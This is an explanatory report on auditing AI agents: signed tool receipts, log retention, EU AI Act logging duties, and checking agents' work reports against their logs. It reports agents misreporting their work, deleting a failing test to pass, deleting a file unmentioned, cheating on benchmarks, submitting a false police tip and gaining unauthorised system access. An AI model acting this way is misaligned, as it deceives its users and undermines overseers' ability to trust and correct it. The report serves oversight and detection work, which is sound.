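Anyone can compute a hash, and a program can compute one for data it made up. A signed *receipt* is harder to fake because making one requires a secret key.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the harness runs the tool, stores a receipt and passes the receipt's id to the model with the output. The receipt includes the tool's name, the time, the duration, the number of results, and hashes of the input and the output. The harness also adds a code that it computes with a key the model can't access. If the model reports an email search and cites a receipt that doesn't exist, software can reject the claim without judging its plausibility.

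In the published format, a receipt's code covers the id, the tool's name, both hashes and the time, but not the number of results or the duration. Someone could change "3 results" to "30" and the receipt would still pass, so a careful reader would recount the results from the stored output. The code also relies on a shared key, so anyone who can check a receipt can forge one. That is acceptable inside one company, but outsiders won't treat the receipt as proof.

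*Epistemic Guard* signs its receipts with public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of the private key can make. Each receipt records separately whether the tool ran and whether it succeeded. The public programming interface has no function for signing the model's prose, so a final report can't pass as a receipt.

In both designs the signing software belongs to the operator, who may have something to hide. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving the request sign instead, and compares this with other schemes. One, ActionReceipt, deliberately has the agent sign. Another, from the company Attested Intelligence, puts the signing key in a proxy that the operator runs between the agent and its tools, and links the receipts in a hash chain.

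| Who signs | Example | What a valid receipt shows | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | ActionReceipt | The holder of the agent's key made this statement | The statement is false |
| The harness | *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* | The harness recorded this call and this output | A faulty harness, or a tool that returned a false result |
| The operator's proxy | Attested Intelligence | The call passed through the proxy | Calls that took another route, or an operator who signs new versions |
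| The receiving service | *Notarized Agents* | The service accepted this request | A mistake by the service, or a request that nobody authorised |

In the refund example, a receipt from the payment service would show $85. Comparing it with the harness's entry would expose the error that the hash chain had preserved. The receipt wouldn't show that the customer deserved a refund. A missing receipt is ambiguous, because the service may have refused the request or the harness may have lost the reply.

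The model providers' existing signatures are not evidence that a tool ran. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that Anthropic signs the blocks that hold Claude's reasoning so that its servers can confirm that Claude produced them. OpenAI's strict mode checks the structure of a tool call but doesn't sign it, and AWS Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, logs calls but doesn't sign each one.

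Signed receipts from the receiving service are hard to add, mainly because the operator can't do it alone. Every service has to manage a key pair, publish the public key and agree on a format. Until a service does this, an operator can get much of the benefit by saving the service's transaction ID and later looking it up through an account the agent can't use.

### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't normally read or change. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The signed hash is called an *attestation*. If it matches the hash of the published program, an outsider knows which code is running. If the receipt-signing key never leaves the protected area, the operator can't secretly substitute a program that signs false receipts.

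Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is correct. An attested copy of Claude Code would still log the placeholder from Holmwood's test instead of the computer's real name. The protected program also depends on outside input, so a tool's false reply would still get a valid signature.

Attestation is expensive. It requires suitable machines, software adapted to run in the protected area, and a new published hash for every update, which for coding agents can mean several a week. Processor flaws have broken such protections before. For a company checking its own agents, separate storage and a copied fingerprint are enough. Attestation makes more sense when the people relying on the log have reason to distrust the company that produces it.

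### How long to keep records

On 18 July 2026, an automated test at Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site for tips on unsolved murders. As ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports, the model filled out the form, indicating it might have information about a real case when it had none. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October.

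The police also had a record of the tip, but nobody there knew its significance. After Anthropic contacted them, they found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. This confirmed that the submission had gone through. The tip read as if a person had sent it, so Anthropic's log was needed to identify the author. If Anthropic had kept its test logs for only 30 days, it would probably never have made the connection.

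Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four categories of such behaviour. It names none of the organisations involved and describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police agreed their safeguards had limited the impact but called the delay "unacceptable". Both positions are reasonable. A spam filter kept the harm small, and the saved logs made it possible to discover the incident late, but discovering it sooner would have required searching them earlier.

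Another incident took much longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across that set in August and found a fourth incident in it, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, passed 9.2 million of them to a second stage, and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic could not have found the fourth incident or run the wider search if it had deleted old transcripts on a short schedule.

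The default settings of common tools are much shorter than that:

| Record | Default retention | An event from 72 days ago |
|---|---|---|
| Git events, such as pushes, in GitHub's audit log | 7 days | Gone |
| Claude Code's local transcripts | 30 days | Gone |
| Event history in AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's log of account activity | 90 days | Available for another 18 days |
| Other events in GitHub's audit log | 180 days | Available for another 108 days |

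Vendors change these retention periods, so an operator should check the current value and copy records elsewhere before they expire. The `cleanupPeriodDays` setting controls Claude Code's limit. A reader can compare two records only until the first one expires. For example, a year of transcripts is of limited use for tracing a push if the server kept its record of who pushed it for only a week.

A sensible retention period is longer than a problem might take to come to light. For the team of twenty, a year of transcripts is about 43 GB, or $86 a month at the $2 per gigabyte assumed earlier. Two years of telemetry without content adds about 10 GB. Privacy is a better reason than storage cost to delete records sooner.

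If the chain contains a hash of each entry's content instead of the content itself, the operator can delete the content after a year and keep the chain intact. Anyone who still has a copy can then prove that it is genuine. The program should mix a random value into each hash and delete that value along with the content, because otherwise someone could recover a short item, such as a phone number, by hashing every possibility. When someone discovers an incident, the operator should first suspend all automatic deletion.

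Outsiders may not get to see a log even if one exists. In a letter of 2 September, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he had requested about several cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand transcripts but could remove non-public information from the published findings.

### What the law requires

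The European Union's AI Act has three provisions on logs, which apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists the main uses that count as high-risk, including screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. The provisions would therefore cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but normally not one that edits a company's website.

| Provision | Whom it binds | Duty |
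|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Providers, who develop a system and market it | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for a suitable period, and for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployers, who use a system in their work | Keep the logs under their control for the same minimum period |

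Other EU or national law, especially the rules on personal data, can change the six-month period. The phrase "under their control" matters for agents because their records are often split between organizations. If a bank runs an agent through an outside company's servers, the bank and the company may each hold logs that the other can't see.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), which took effect on 27 July. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act, which contains these articles, now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, confirms that date for the uses in Annex III. For high-risk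 AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies.

The legal minimum is a poor target for an operator who wants to find problems. A company that kept its logs for exactly six months would have lost the record of the incident that Anthropic found in the overlooked transcripts, because any event from January is more than six months old in August.

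The Act is also vague about what logs must contain. Article 12 requires systems to log events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system, but it doesn't mention tool arguments, hash chains or separate storage. It doesn't settle whether a log with only tool names and durations is enough, though such a log would be hard to defend for an agent whose potential for harm depends on the arguments.

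Technical standards could fill in the detail. In 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were drafting a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. For receipts, *Notarized Agents* cites a 2026 proposal by Tom Farley to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. The proposal defines a portable signed format for decisions about whether one machine may access another. Anyone can submit such a proposal, and nobody has to follow it. The task force also has a working group on verifiable records for supply chains, but as of June 2026 the group had no draft covering agents' tool calls. Because there is no agreed format, a company buying a receipt system should make sure it can export the receipts, the public keys and instructions for checking the receipts without the vendor's software.

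## Matching an agent's claims to the record

Even with a complete, protected log, someone has to check each claim in an agent's final report against it to find out which are true. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from SWE-chat, the public collection of coding sessions. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim was false or went further than the agent's records could support, and 57 contained three or more such claims. The 37% figure is a good estimate of how often an ordinary coding report contains something a reader shouldn't rely on, but it includes claims that may be true but lack evidence, so it doesn't measure how often reports contain falsehoods.

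### From sentences to verdicts

The comparison takes four steps:

1. Split the report into single claims. "I updated the parser and pushed the fix" contains two, and one can be true without the other.
2. Sort the claims into actions, things not done, and outcomes.
3. Link each claim to the tool call that would support it, and read that call's result as well as its arguments.
4. Mark every claim that has no such call, or whose call shows something different.

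Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted claims into the same three groups. Each group needs its own kind of evidence:

| Type | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "I edited `config.py`." | A successful edit to that file |
| Thing not done | "I did not change the database." | A complete record with no call that changed it |
| Outcome | "All tests pass." | A run of all the tests, its printed result, and no relevant change afterwards |

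One matching tool call is enough to refute an agent's claim that it didn't do something. To confirm the claim, the reader has to search the whole record, and any gaps in the record make the conclusion less certain.

An "unsupported" claim may still be true. In one SWE-chat session, the agent reported "Created PR #117", but the log contained only calls that inspected an automated build and read some files. The pull request may exist, but the log doesn't show that the agent created it. If the relevant part of the log is missing, the right verdict is "unresolved".

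Each verdict should cite the call it rests on, so that someone else can recheck it in seconds. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) requires this of a model judge. The judge must give a location for each piece of evidence and cite both the log and the final state when they disagree.

### Why "all tests pass" needs a test run

If the harness logged a successful edit to `config.py`, the agent's claim that it edited the file is true, even if the edit was bad. The claim "all tests pass" is about the condition of the software, and only a test run can confirm it. The run confirms it only for the tests it included and the code as it stood at that moment.

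Agents sometimes say that code works when they have changed it since testing it. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, checked the builders' final reports against the record and found that the record contradicted nine of them. All nine claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was contradicted. Six of the nine were about newly built agents, and in four of those the builder said that code worked when its final version had never been run. *Assay* (2026), a tool that keeps a signed ledger of claims about a codebase, addresses this by treating a claim's evidence as stale once the code changes.

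The evidence also has to be about the same object as the claim, such as the same pull request or software version. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent pushed a fix and reported that it was "already on that PR", but the pull request had been closed by a merge over an hour before the fix existed. In another, the agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that showed an older version. Both sessions contain a successful call, so a search for a push or a health check would have found apparent support for the claim.

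Outcome claims deserve most of a checker's time. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, and 69% of them overstated what the work had achieved. Wrong accounts of actions, numbers or check results made up 13%. (Users may object to the overstatements more often, because a broken feature is easier to notice than a wrong count.)

An agent's claim can match the record and still be of little use. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents add features to a project in stages, the agent's own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the benchmark's hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. A truthful report of "my tests pass" would therefore have given the user almost no information about whether the feature worked.

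### A session with twelve tool calls

In this constructed example, a user asks an agent to stop an online shop from charging sales tax on gift cards. The log contains twelve calls:

| Call | What the agent called | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read `tax.py` | Whole file |
| 2 | Search for `gift_card` | Matches in `tax.py`, `cart.py`, `refund.py`, `test_tax.py` and `test_cart.py` |
| 3 | Read `cart.py` | Whole file |
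| 4 | Edit `tax.py` | Success |
| 5 | Run `pytest test_tax.py` | 17 passed, 1 failed: a $50 gift card still costs $55 |
| 6 | Read `test_tax.py` | Whole file |
| 7 | Edit `test_tax.py` | Success: the failing test is gone |
| 8 | Run `pytest test_tax.py` | 17 passed |
| 9 | Edit `cart.py` | Success: totals round differently |
| 10 | Run `rm rates_backup.csv` | Success |
| 11 | Run `git diff --stat` | Changes in `tax.py`, `cart.py` and `test_tax.py` |
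| 12 | Run `git commit -am "Fix gift card tax"` | New commit |

The final report has five sentences:

> I read `tax.py` and `cart.py` in full. I changed the tax rule in `tax.py` and the rounding in `cart.py`. I did not touch the refund code. All tests pass, and gift cards are no longer taxed. I committed the changes and pushed them to the server.

These sentences contain nine claims:

| Claim | Type | Evidence | Verdict |
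|---|---|---|---|
| Read `tax.py` in full | Action | Call 1 | Supported |
| Read `cart.py` in full | Action | Call 3 | Supported |
| Changed the tax rule | Action | Call 4 | Supported |
| Changed the rounding | Action | Call 9 | Supported |
| Did not touch the refund code | Not done | No call edits `refund.py`, and call 11 doesn't list it | Supported |
| All tests pass | Outcome | Call 8 covers one test file | Unsupported |
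| Gift cards are no longer taxed | Outcome | Call 5 shows the tax | Contradicted |
| Committed the changes | Action | Call 12 | Supported |
| Pushed them to the server | Action | None | Unsupported |

The record supports six of the agent's nine claims, or 67%. That overall rate hides a difference between types of claim. The record supports five of the six claims about actions but neither of the two about outcomes, and the user asked for an outcome.

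The record doesn't support the agent's claim that "All tests pass". The agent never ran `test_cart.py`, it changed `cart.py` after its last test run, and it got a clean result by deleting the test that had failed. The record contradicts the claim about gift cards more directly. Call 5 shows the tax still being charged after the agent's only edit to `tax.py`, and a change in rounding can't account for $5.

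The score also depends on the unit being counted. Three of the five sentences are fully supported (60%), while four contain at least one supported claim (80%). Anyone who publishes a share of supported claims should therefore say how they split the report.

### From the log back to the report

This procedure starts from the agent's report, so it can't reveal an action the agent never mentioned. A user who checked all nine claims would discover that gift cards were still taxed, but not that the agent had deleted `rates_backup.csv`. If Git wasn't tracking that file, the commit wouldn't show the deletion either.

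To find such actions, the reader has to go through the log and check whether the report mentions each important call. In the example, calls 1, 3, 4, 9 and 12 already support a claim. Four of the other seven are important: the failed test, the edit that removed it, the narrower test run and the deleted backup. The search, the reading of `test_tax.py` and the list of changes don't matter much.

A reader can check a log with hundreds of calls more quickly by first filtering for deletions, messages, payments, changes to access rights, edits to tests, and errors. The reader can then judge whether the user would have wanted to know about each one, which an omission score can't measure.

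*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) automates part of this search. It compares a coding agent's final message with its command log and counts the runs in which the agent executed a destructive command without mentioning it or claimed that tests passed without running any. The method relies on fixed lists of text strings, so it should catch `rm` easily but could miss a deletion inside a script.

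### Systems that lead a person to the evidence

Several research groups have built software to find or store these links. In each case below, the developers also ran the tests.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) turns a session into a graph that a reviewer can follow backwards from a claim. The prototype uses Codex's hooks to copy the transcript as the agent works. Ordinary code then splits the transcript into records of messages, calls and results. A model groups these records into units of work, such as a command with its output, and groups the units into phases, such as inspecting or validating. The model also adds labelled links between them. A `supports` link goes from evidence to a claim, and a `checked_by` link goes from a change to the test that examined it. To check a claim about an outcome, a reviewer needs the `checked_by` link.

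In one of Kim and colleagues' two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library. After its first tests passed, the agent noticed a problem with missing nodes, fixed it and ran the tests again. Its final status mentioned one passing run, while the graph showed which run had covered which behaviour. Kim and colleagues give no accuracy figures and did not test the system with outside users, so the case studies show what it can display but not how often its links are right. They warn that the model's groupings and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. A missing `supports` link is therefore a reason to open the transcript, but it doesn't prove that the agent's claim is unsupported.

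*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) does a similar job for agents that browse the web, and there is more evidence for it. The researchers first labelled 96 runs by hand and found that only a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. HANSEL uses a model to pick out the pages the agent relied on, then reopens them as live pages with the agent's filters and searches restored and the relevant text highlighted. If an agent looked for apartments in the wrong town, the user can see the location and correct it on the page.

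The model found about 182 of the 211 pages the researchers had marked as evidence (86%), and 80% of the pages it selected were correct. An empty evidence view would make it obvious when no page the agent visited supports its answer, as in one run where the agent named a wheelchair-accessible bar from memory.

Fourteen people then checked eight answers each, half of them wrong, using HANSEL for four and a standard view for the other four. When they ended with the right answer, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 without it. They were right on 46 of 56 tasks with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet their average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL, compared with 4.82 without it. In 9 of the 28 cases where the agent's answer was wrong, participants using HANSEL failed to reach the right one. Some checked only whether the agent had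 taken the expected steps, not whether those steps were correct.

### Systems that store or judge the links

Finding the evidence for a claim afterwards would be easier if the agent's software stored each claim separately. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for agents that run experiments and write papers. Each claim gets its own id, a reference to its evidence, the exact value used, and a verdict from a named checker. Suppose a draft gives a result of 87.4 and the experiment's table has 84.7. The checker adds a "fail" with both numbers, and a reviewer can find it by searching for failed claims instead of reading thousands of log entries. A corrected claim doesn't overwrite the old one, so the error stays visible.

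The proposal is sensible, but so far it is only a design. Yin and colleagues suggest testing whether it helps reviewers find unsupported claims faster, but they haven't run that test yet. Someone also has to decide which statements in a long paper should have a record.

*TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to link its own claims to its tool calls. The model answers questions about images using tools such as text recognition and web search. For each sentence it writes, it cites the tool call and the piece of evidence behind it, and labels the sentence's relation to that evidence as quotation, compression or inference. During training, a checker tests whether the call exists, the evidence is genuine and the relation holds. If any citation fails, the whole answer earns no reward.

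On 2,550 test questions, the model's traceability score was 93.6%, and its citations matched the reference citations with an F1 of 90.5%. It answered 78.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.9% for the same base model trained to use tools without citing them. It also made 30% fewer tool calls. If the traceability and accuracy scores both count whole answers, at least 15% of the answers were fully traceable but wrong.

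Models generated the reference citations and judged whether citations were valid, so the scores partly measure agreement between models. Yu and colleagues note that a valid citation doesn't prove that the model used the evidence. Their task involves no edits, messages or payments, so the results don't show how well an agent would cite its own actions.

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, explain an agent's log after it runs, without interfering with the agent. Their system splits the user's request into requirements. At each step, a model marks whether the agent is acting as if a requirement has been met and whether the log contains evidence for that. Ordinary code discards citations to evidence that doesn't exist and compares the two marks. If the agent acts as if a requirement has been met but the log has no evidence for it, the step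 gets the label "ungrounded". A model then writes a summary from these labels.

The system processed 548 logs of question-answering agents. For 32 of the logs, a person had written a reference version, and the system's structured reports matched 82% of it on average. The same model, prompted to fill in the same format directly, matched 6%, although the scoring was harsh because any error in an entry made the whole entry wrong. Human raters judged 12 of 26 summaries that the model wrote directly from the log to be unfaithful to it, but rejected none of the 32 from the full system. Asking a model to summarise a log in one step therefore looks risky, at least with the small model used in these tests.

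One of the system's rules is too lenient for checking claims. It treats a requirement as grounded even if the only evidence is the agent's own text, such as a reflection. Under this rule, the agent's statement "I pushed the fix" would count as evidence that it had.

Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector is the closest to an automatic version of the four-step procedure. It gives a recent model, GPT-6 Astra, the report, the log up to that point and a guide to common kinds of false claim. The model has to find the claims, compare them with the log and cite evidence. The researchers compared it with the same model given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. The counts below follow from the rates they published for 2,356 hand-labelled claims:

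| | FaithDetector | One-line request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 421 of 484 | 289 of 484 |
| False alarms | 42 of 1,872 | 78 of 1,872 |

The difference is large, but it doesn't show which part of the method helped. The one-line request didn't include an instruction to go through every claim, and that alone might explain much of the gain. The same team also wrote the guide and the labels. Some false alarms occurred because FaithDetector was too strict. It flagged one agent's report that `npm install`, which installs a project's packages, had created a lock file. The command normally creates one, but no later call had confirmed that the file existed.

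Besides reading the log, a checker can test an outcome directly. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) extracts claims, runs checks and keeps the evidence for each verdict. On 445 runs of command-line tasks, it was more accurate than any competing model judge tested. *Beyond the Text* (2026) reruns the code behind research papers that agents have written. If an agent reports that its tests passed, rerunning them shows whether they pass now, but not whether the agent had any basis for the claim when it wrote the report.

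### Text rules, model judges and human reading

| Method | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Text rules | Almost nothing to run, but someone has to write and test them | Accepting a test run that was too narrow or too early, or missing an unusual wording |
| Model judge | Thousands of tokens for a short run, over 100,000 for a long one | Accepting a confident claim without evidence |
| Human reading | About a minute per step | Overlooking steps in a long log, and disagreeing on borderline claims |

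Text rules work well when a claim names something specific. A search for `git push` settles the last claim in the example. In the SWE-chat study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, rules decided 45% of the claims, and a model judged nearly all the rest. But rules for outcomes are fragile. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) uses one that looks for a test run, a passing last run and a closing claim of success. The gift-card session would meet all three conditions. After one revision, the part that detects success claims agreed with a further check on 18 of 20 cases. Under an independently written version of the rules, 56.3% of sessions met all three conditions, instead of 61.3%.

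A model judge can interpret that session, but it has to process more text. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), one judging method used between 6,200 and 12,600 tokens per phone-app run, depending on the model. The 60-call coding session in the earlier storage estimate would take about 170,000 tokens, assuming four characters per token.

A judge's leniency depends partly on what it is shown. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a judge that read whole runs wrongly passed 79 criteria and wrongly failed 69, so it had no strong bias either way. A judge that assessed each step separately wrongly passed 188. In the study by Vineis and colleagues, the model judge gave a low overall rating to only 11 of the 33 summaries that people had rated low. Some judges of phone agents were instead too strict, because they relied on the last screenshot and missed evidence of success from earlier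 in the run.

If software can inspect the result directly, using it is usually better than asking a model to judge the result. In *OpenComputer* (2026), hard-coded checks of the end state matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, and a model judge matched them on 95.

Human reading is the standard for all these comparisons, but it is slow. The HANSEL researchers spent about 20 hours labelling 1,177 steps. It makes sense to use rules for named files and commands, have a model propose a matching tool call for each remaining claim, and reserve human review for outcomes and irreversible actions. Advani's text classifiers can help choose which sessions to read. For the same amount of human reading, they led reviewers to four to eight times as many false successes as the best model judge did.

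### How a lenient judge changes the total

Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 claims, 20 of them unsupported. A judge catches only 40% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of the supported ones:

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Unsupported | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The judge flags 12% of claims as unsupported when the true share is 20%, and a third of its flags are wrong. It also understates the difference between agents. If a better agent made only 10 unsupported claims in 100, the judge would flag 4 of those and about 4.5 of the other 90, for a score of about 8.5%. The true share would be half as large, but the score would fall only from 12% to 8.5%. At FaithDetector's published error rates, the scores would be about 19% and 11%.

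If someone has measured the judge's errors on hand-checked claims, they can correct the total:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The corrected share of unsupported claims here is (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.40 − 0.05), or 20%. The correction needs a catch rate measured on a decent sample. If the 40% rate came from only 20 unsupported claims, the real rate could easily be 30% or 50%, which would make the corrected share 28% or 16%. The correction also doesn't identify which 12 of the 88 accepted claims are unsupported.

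The correction fails if the judge is more lenient with one agent than with another. This could easily happen, because confident closing language sways model judges and some agents use more of it. Before comparing two agents, an evaluator should check a sample of each agent's claims by hand.

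## Reading agent logs in evaluations

A user checking one report can stop once they know whether its claims are true, but an evaluator has to reduce thousands of runs to a few numbers. Other people, few of whom will open a log, then use those numbers to choose a model or decide whether to release it.

### From a run to a score

The agent works on a task and the harness stores a transcript. A *parser*, a program that turns stored text into structured records, picks out the tool calls and the final answer. A grader or detector then labels the run, for example as "correct" or "checked its work". The evaluator decides which runs to count and averages the results. An error at any of these steps can change the score even when the agent's actions are the same.

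| Step | How the score can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Scoring only the final answer | The agent copied the answer from a website, or did some damage on the way to it |
| Labelling the run | A rule counts a repeated tool call as a deliberate check |
| Parsing the transcript | The parser doesn't know the harness's format and loses or invents an event |
| Giving the transcript to a judge | Someone shortened it, and the evidence was in the missing part |
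| Collecting the files | The subagents' tool calls are in files that nobody loaded |
| Counting the runs | A server failure counts as a wrong answer |

How evaluators count cheating can greatly change a result. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, the model cheated so often in these tests that METR's estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR doesn't consider any of these values reliable.

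Shortened transcripts and missing files can make an honest agent look dishonest. Suppose a transcript is 170,000 tokens long and the judge can read only 100,000, so the evaluator keeps the start and the end. If the agent ran its tests in the middle, the judge will find no support for a true claim that they passed. The same happens if a subagent ran the tests and the evaluator loaded only the main transcript. These errors put agents that work longer or delegate more at a disadvantage. An evaluator can catch both errors by recording how much of each transcript the judge received and comparing the number of subagents started with the number of subagent files loaded.

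### Faulty tasks in a customer-service benchmark

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a pass rate alone can't show whether an agent is capable, useful or safe. Their case study is the airline part of τ-Bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark that Advani used. In each of its 50 tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and changes bookings in a database. The study covered 13 models.

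The score was pass^5, which estimates how often an agent would complete the same task five times out of five. For each task, it is

pass^5 = (ways to choose 5 of the successful runs) ÷ (ways to choose 5 of all the runs)

An agent that succeeds in six of eight runs scores 6/56, or 11%, on that task. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues wrote a rubric (instructions for labelling a run) based on tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which more capable agents did worse. They had two models apply it to failed runs, then checked every task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had an expected answer that broke the airline's own policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

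These averages imply that agents scored about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so dropping those tasks is reasonable. But the search started from failures and the rubric applied only to failed runs, so this method could not find tasks that wrongly passed an agent. A fully corrected benchmark might therefore give a score below 40%.

The model judges' verdicts needed a manual check. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that the researchers considered faulty, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. Accepting GPT-5's verdicts unchecked would have meant throwing out 12 sound tasks. Human reviewers also disagreed with each other. The researchers' verdicts differed from those of an earlier manual review by Amazon researchers on 9 of the 50 tasks.

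The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. Thirteen tasks is a small sample and a model did the labelling, but an airline choosing between the two would want to investigate the difference.

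### Labels that don't fit the run

In τ-Bench the faults were mostly in the tasks. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) tested the labels instead. The researchers gave agents arithmetic word problems and a calculator that returned a wrong number on 15% of calls. They knew the right value each time, so they could compare the calculator's output, the value the model used next and each detector's output. They tested eight models, with up to 1,000 runs each.

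One detector looked for verification. It counted a check whenever the agent repeated a calculation it had already made. A reviewer compared the detector's label with the transcript in 81 runs. The published figures give this table:

| | Detector: checked | Detector: not checked |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer: checked | 4 | 2 |
| Reviewer: not checked | 12 | 63 |

The two agreed on 67 of the 81 runs (83%), but a detector that always output "not checked" would have agreed on 75. Cohen's kappa was 0.29. The detector flagged a check in 16 runs and was right in only 4. In the other 12, it flagged repeated calls that weren't real checks, such as those made by an agent stuck in a loop.

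The reviewer chose the runs and could see the automatic labels, so Adeniji and colleagues also had two people label 40 random runs without seeing those labels. The two agreed with each other no better, with a kappa of 0.29. The label "the agent verified its result" may be too vague for anyone to apply consistently, in which case a better detector wouldn't help. A narrower label, such as "the agent repeated the call after receiving the wrong value", would be easier to apply.

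The detector also missed many recoveries. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the model used 6 without repeating the call or mentioning the error. The final answer was right, so a grader would pass the run without learning that the tool was broken. Depending on the model, models silently corrected between 10% and 85% of the faults whose outcome the researchers could determine.

Agents largely stopped checking tool results when they couldn't do the sum without the tool. In a second set of tasks, agents looked up the energies of molecules, and the lookup tool sometimes returned the wrong value, which they used in 681 of 702 cases. They also stopped rerunning faulty calculations, although several had routinely done so with arithmetic. An evaluator who measured checking on easy sums would greatly overestimate how much the same agents would check in a laboratory.

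A correctly applied label can also mislead readers because of its name. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested whether a page of coding rules in a project changes what four coding agents do. Dhuri calls a final message an "over-claim" if it claims completion when fewer than half of a set of hidden tests pass. Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, met this definition in 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, and no other agent did so in the main tasks.

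In all 11 steps, Codex's own tests had passed, as it reported. It had followed one of the written rules strictly and required callers to send an extra identifier with each request. The hidden tests never sent one, so they failed. Dhuri states that the label "over-claim" doesn't mean the agent lied about its tests, though someone who saw only "11 over-claims" would probably assume that it had. The 11 steps come from just four projects, because later steps inherited the first step's mistake.

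### When the parser fails

Dhuri also tried to measure whether the agents read the rules file. The parser for Codex's transcripts marked the file as read in every step, including the 36 steps in which no such file existed. Dhuri noticed the error and dropped the measure. Without those 36 steps, the 100% reading rate might have looked like evidence that the agent reliably read the file.

Claude Code posed the opposite risk, because its harness automatically adds the file's text to the model's context. The agent opened the file with a tool call in 23 of 60 steps, so someone counting only those calls could have concluded that it ignored the rules more than half the time.

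Dhuri's parser captured no commands from the other two harnesses. Gemini CLI's output contained the number of calls to each tool but not the commands, and OpenCode wrote its commands to a separate error stream, which the parser didn't read. Dhuri could therefore check whether the agent ran its tests before its final message in only 288 of 504 steps. The agent had done so in all 288. If the parser had recorded "no" for the other steps, the published rate would have been 57% instead of 100%.

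In Adeniji and colleagues' molecule tasks, when the model gpt-oss-20b made several lookup calls at once, a parsing fault sometimes caused the server to pass on the calls as ordinary text, so no tool ran and the run ended. On tasks with working tools, the model scores 52% if these runs count as wrong answers and 97% if they are excluded.

The 97% is probably too high, though. It covers only about half of the runs, and the fault occurred when the model requested several values at once, which harder questions are more likely to require. Neither figure is a good estimate on its own, so a reader needs both, along with the share of runs that the server handled properly.

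### Tools for reading thousands of runs

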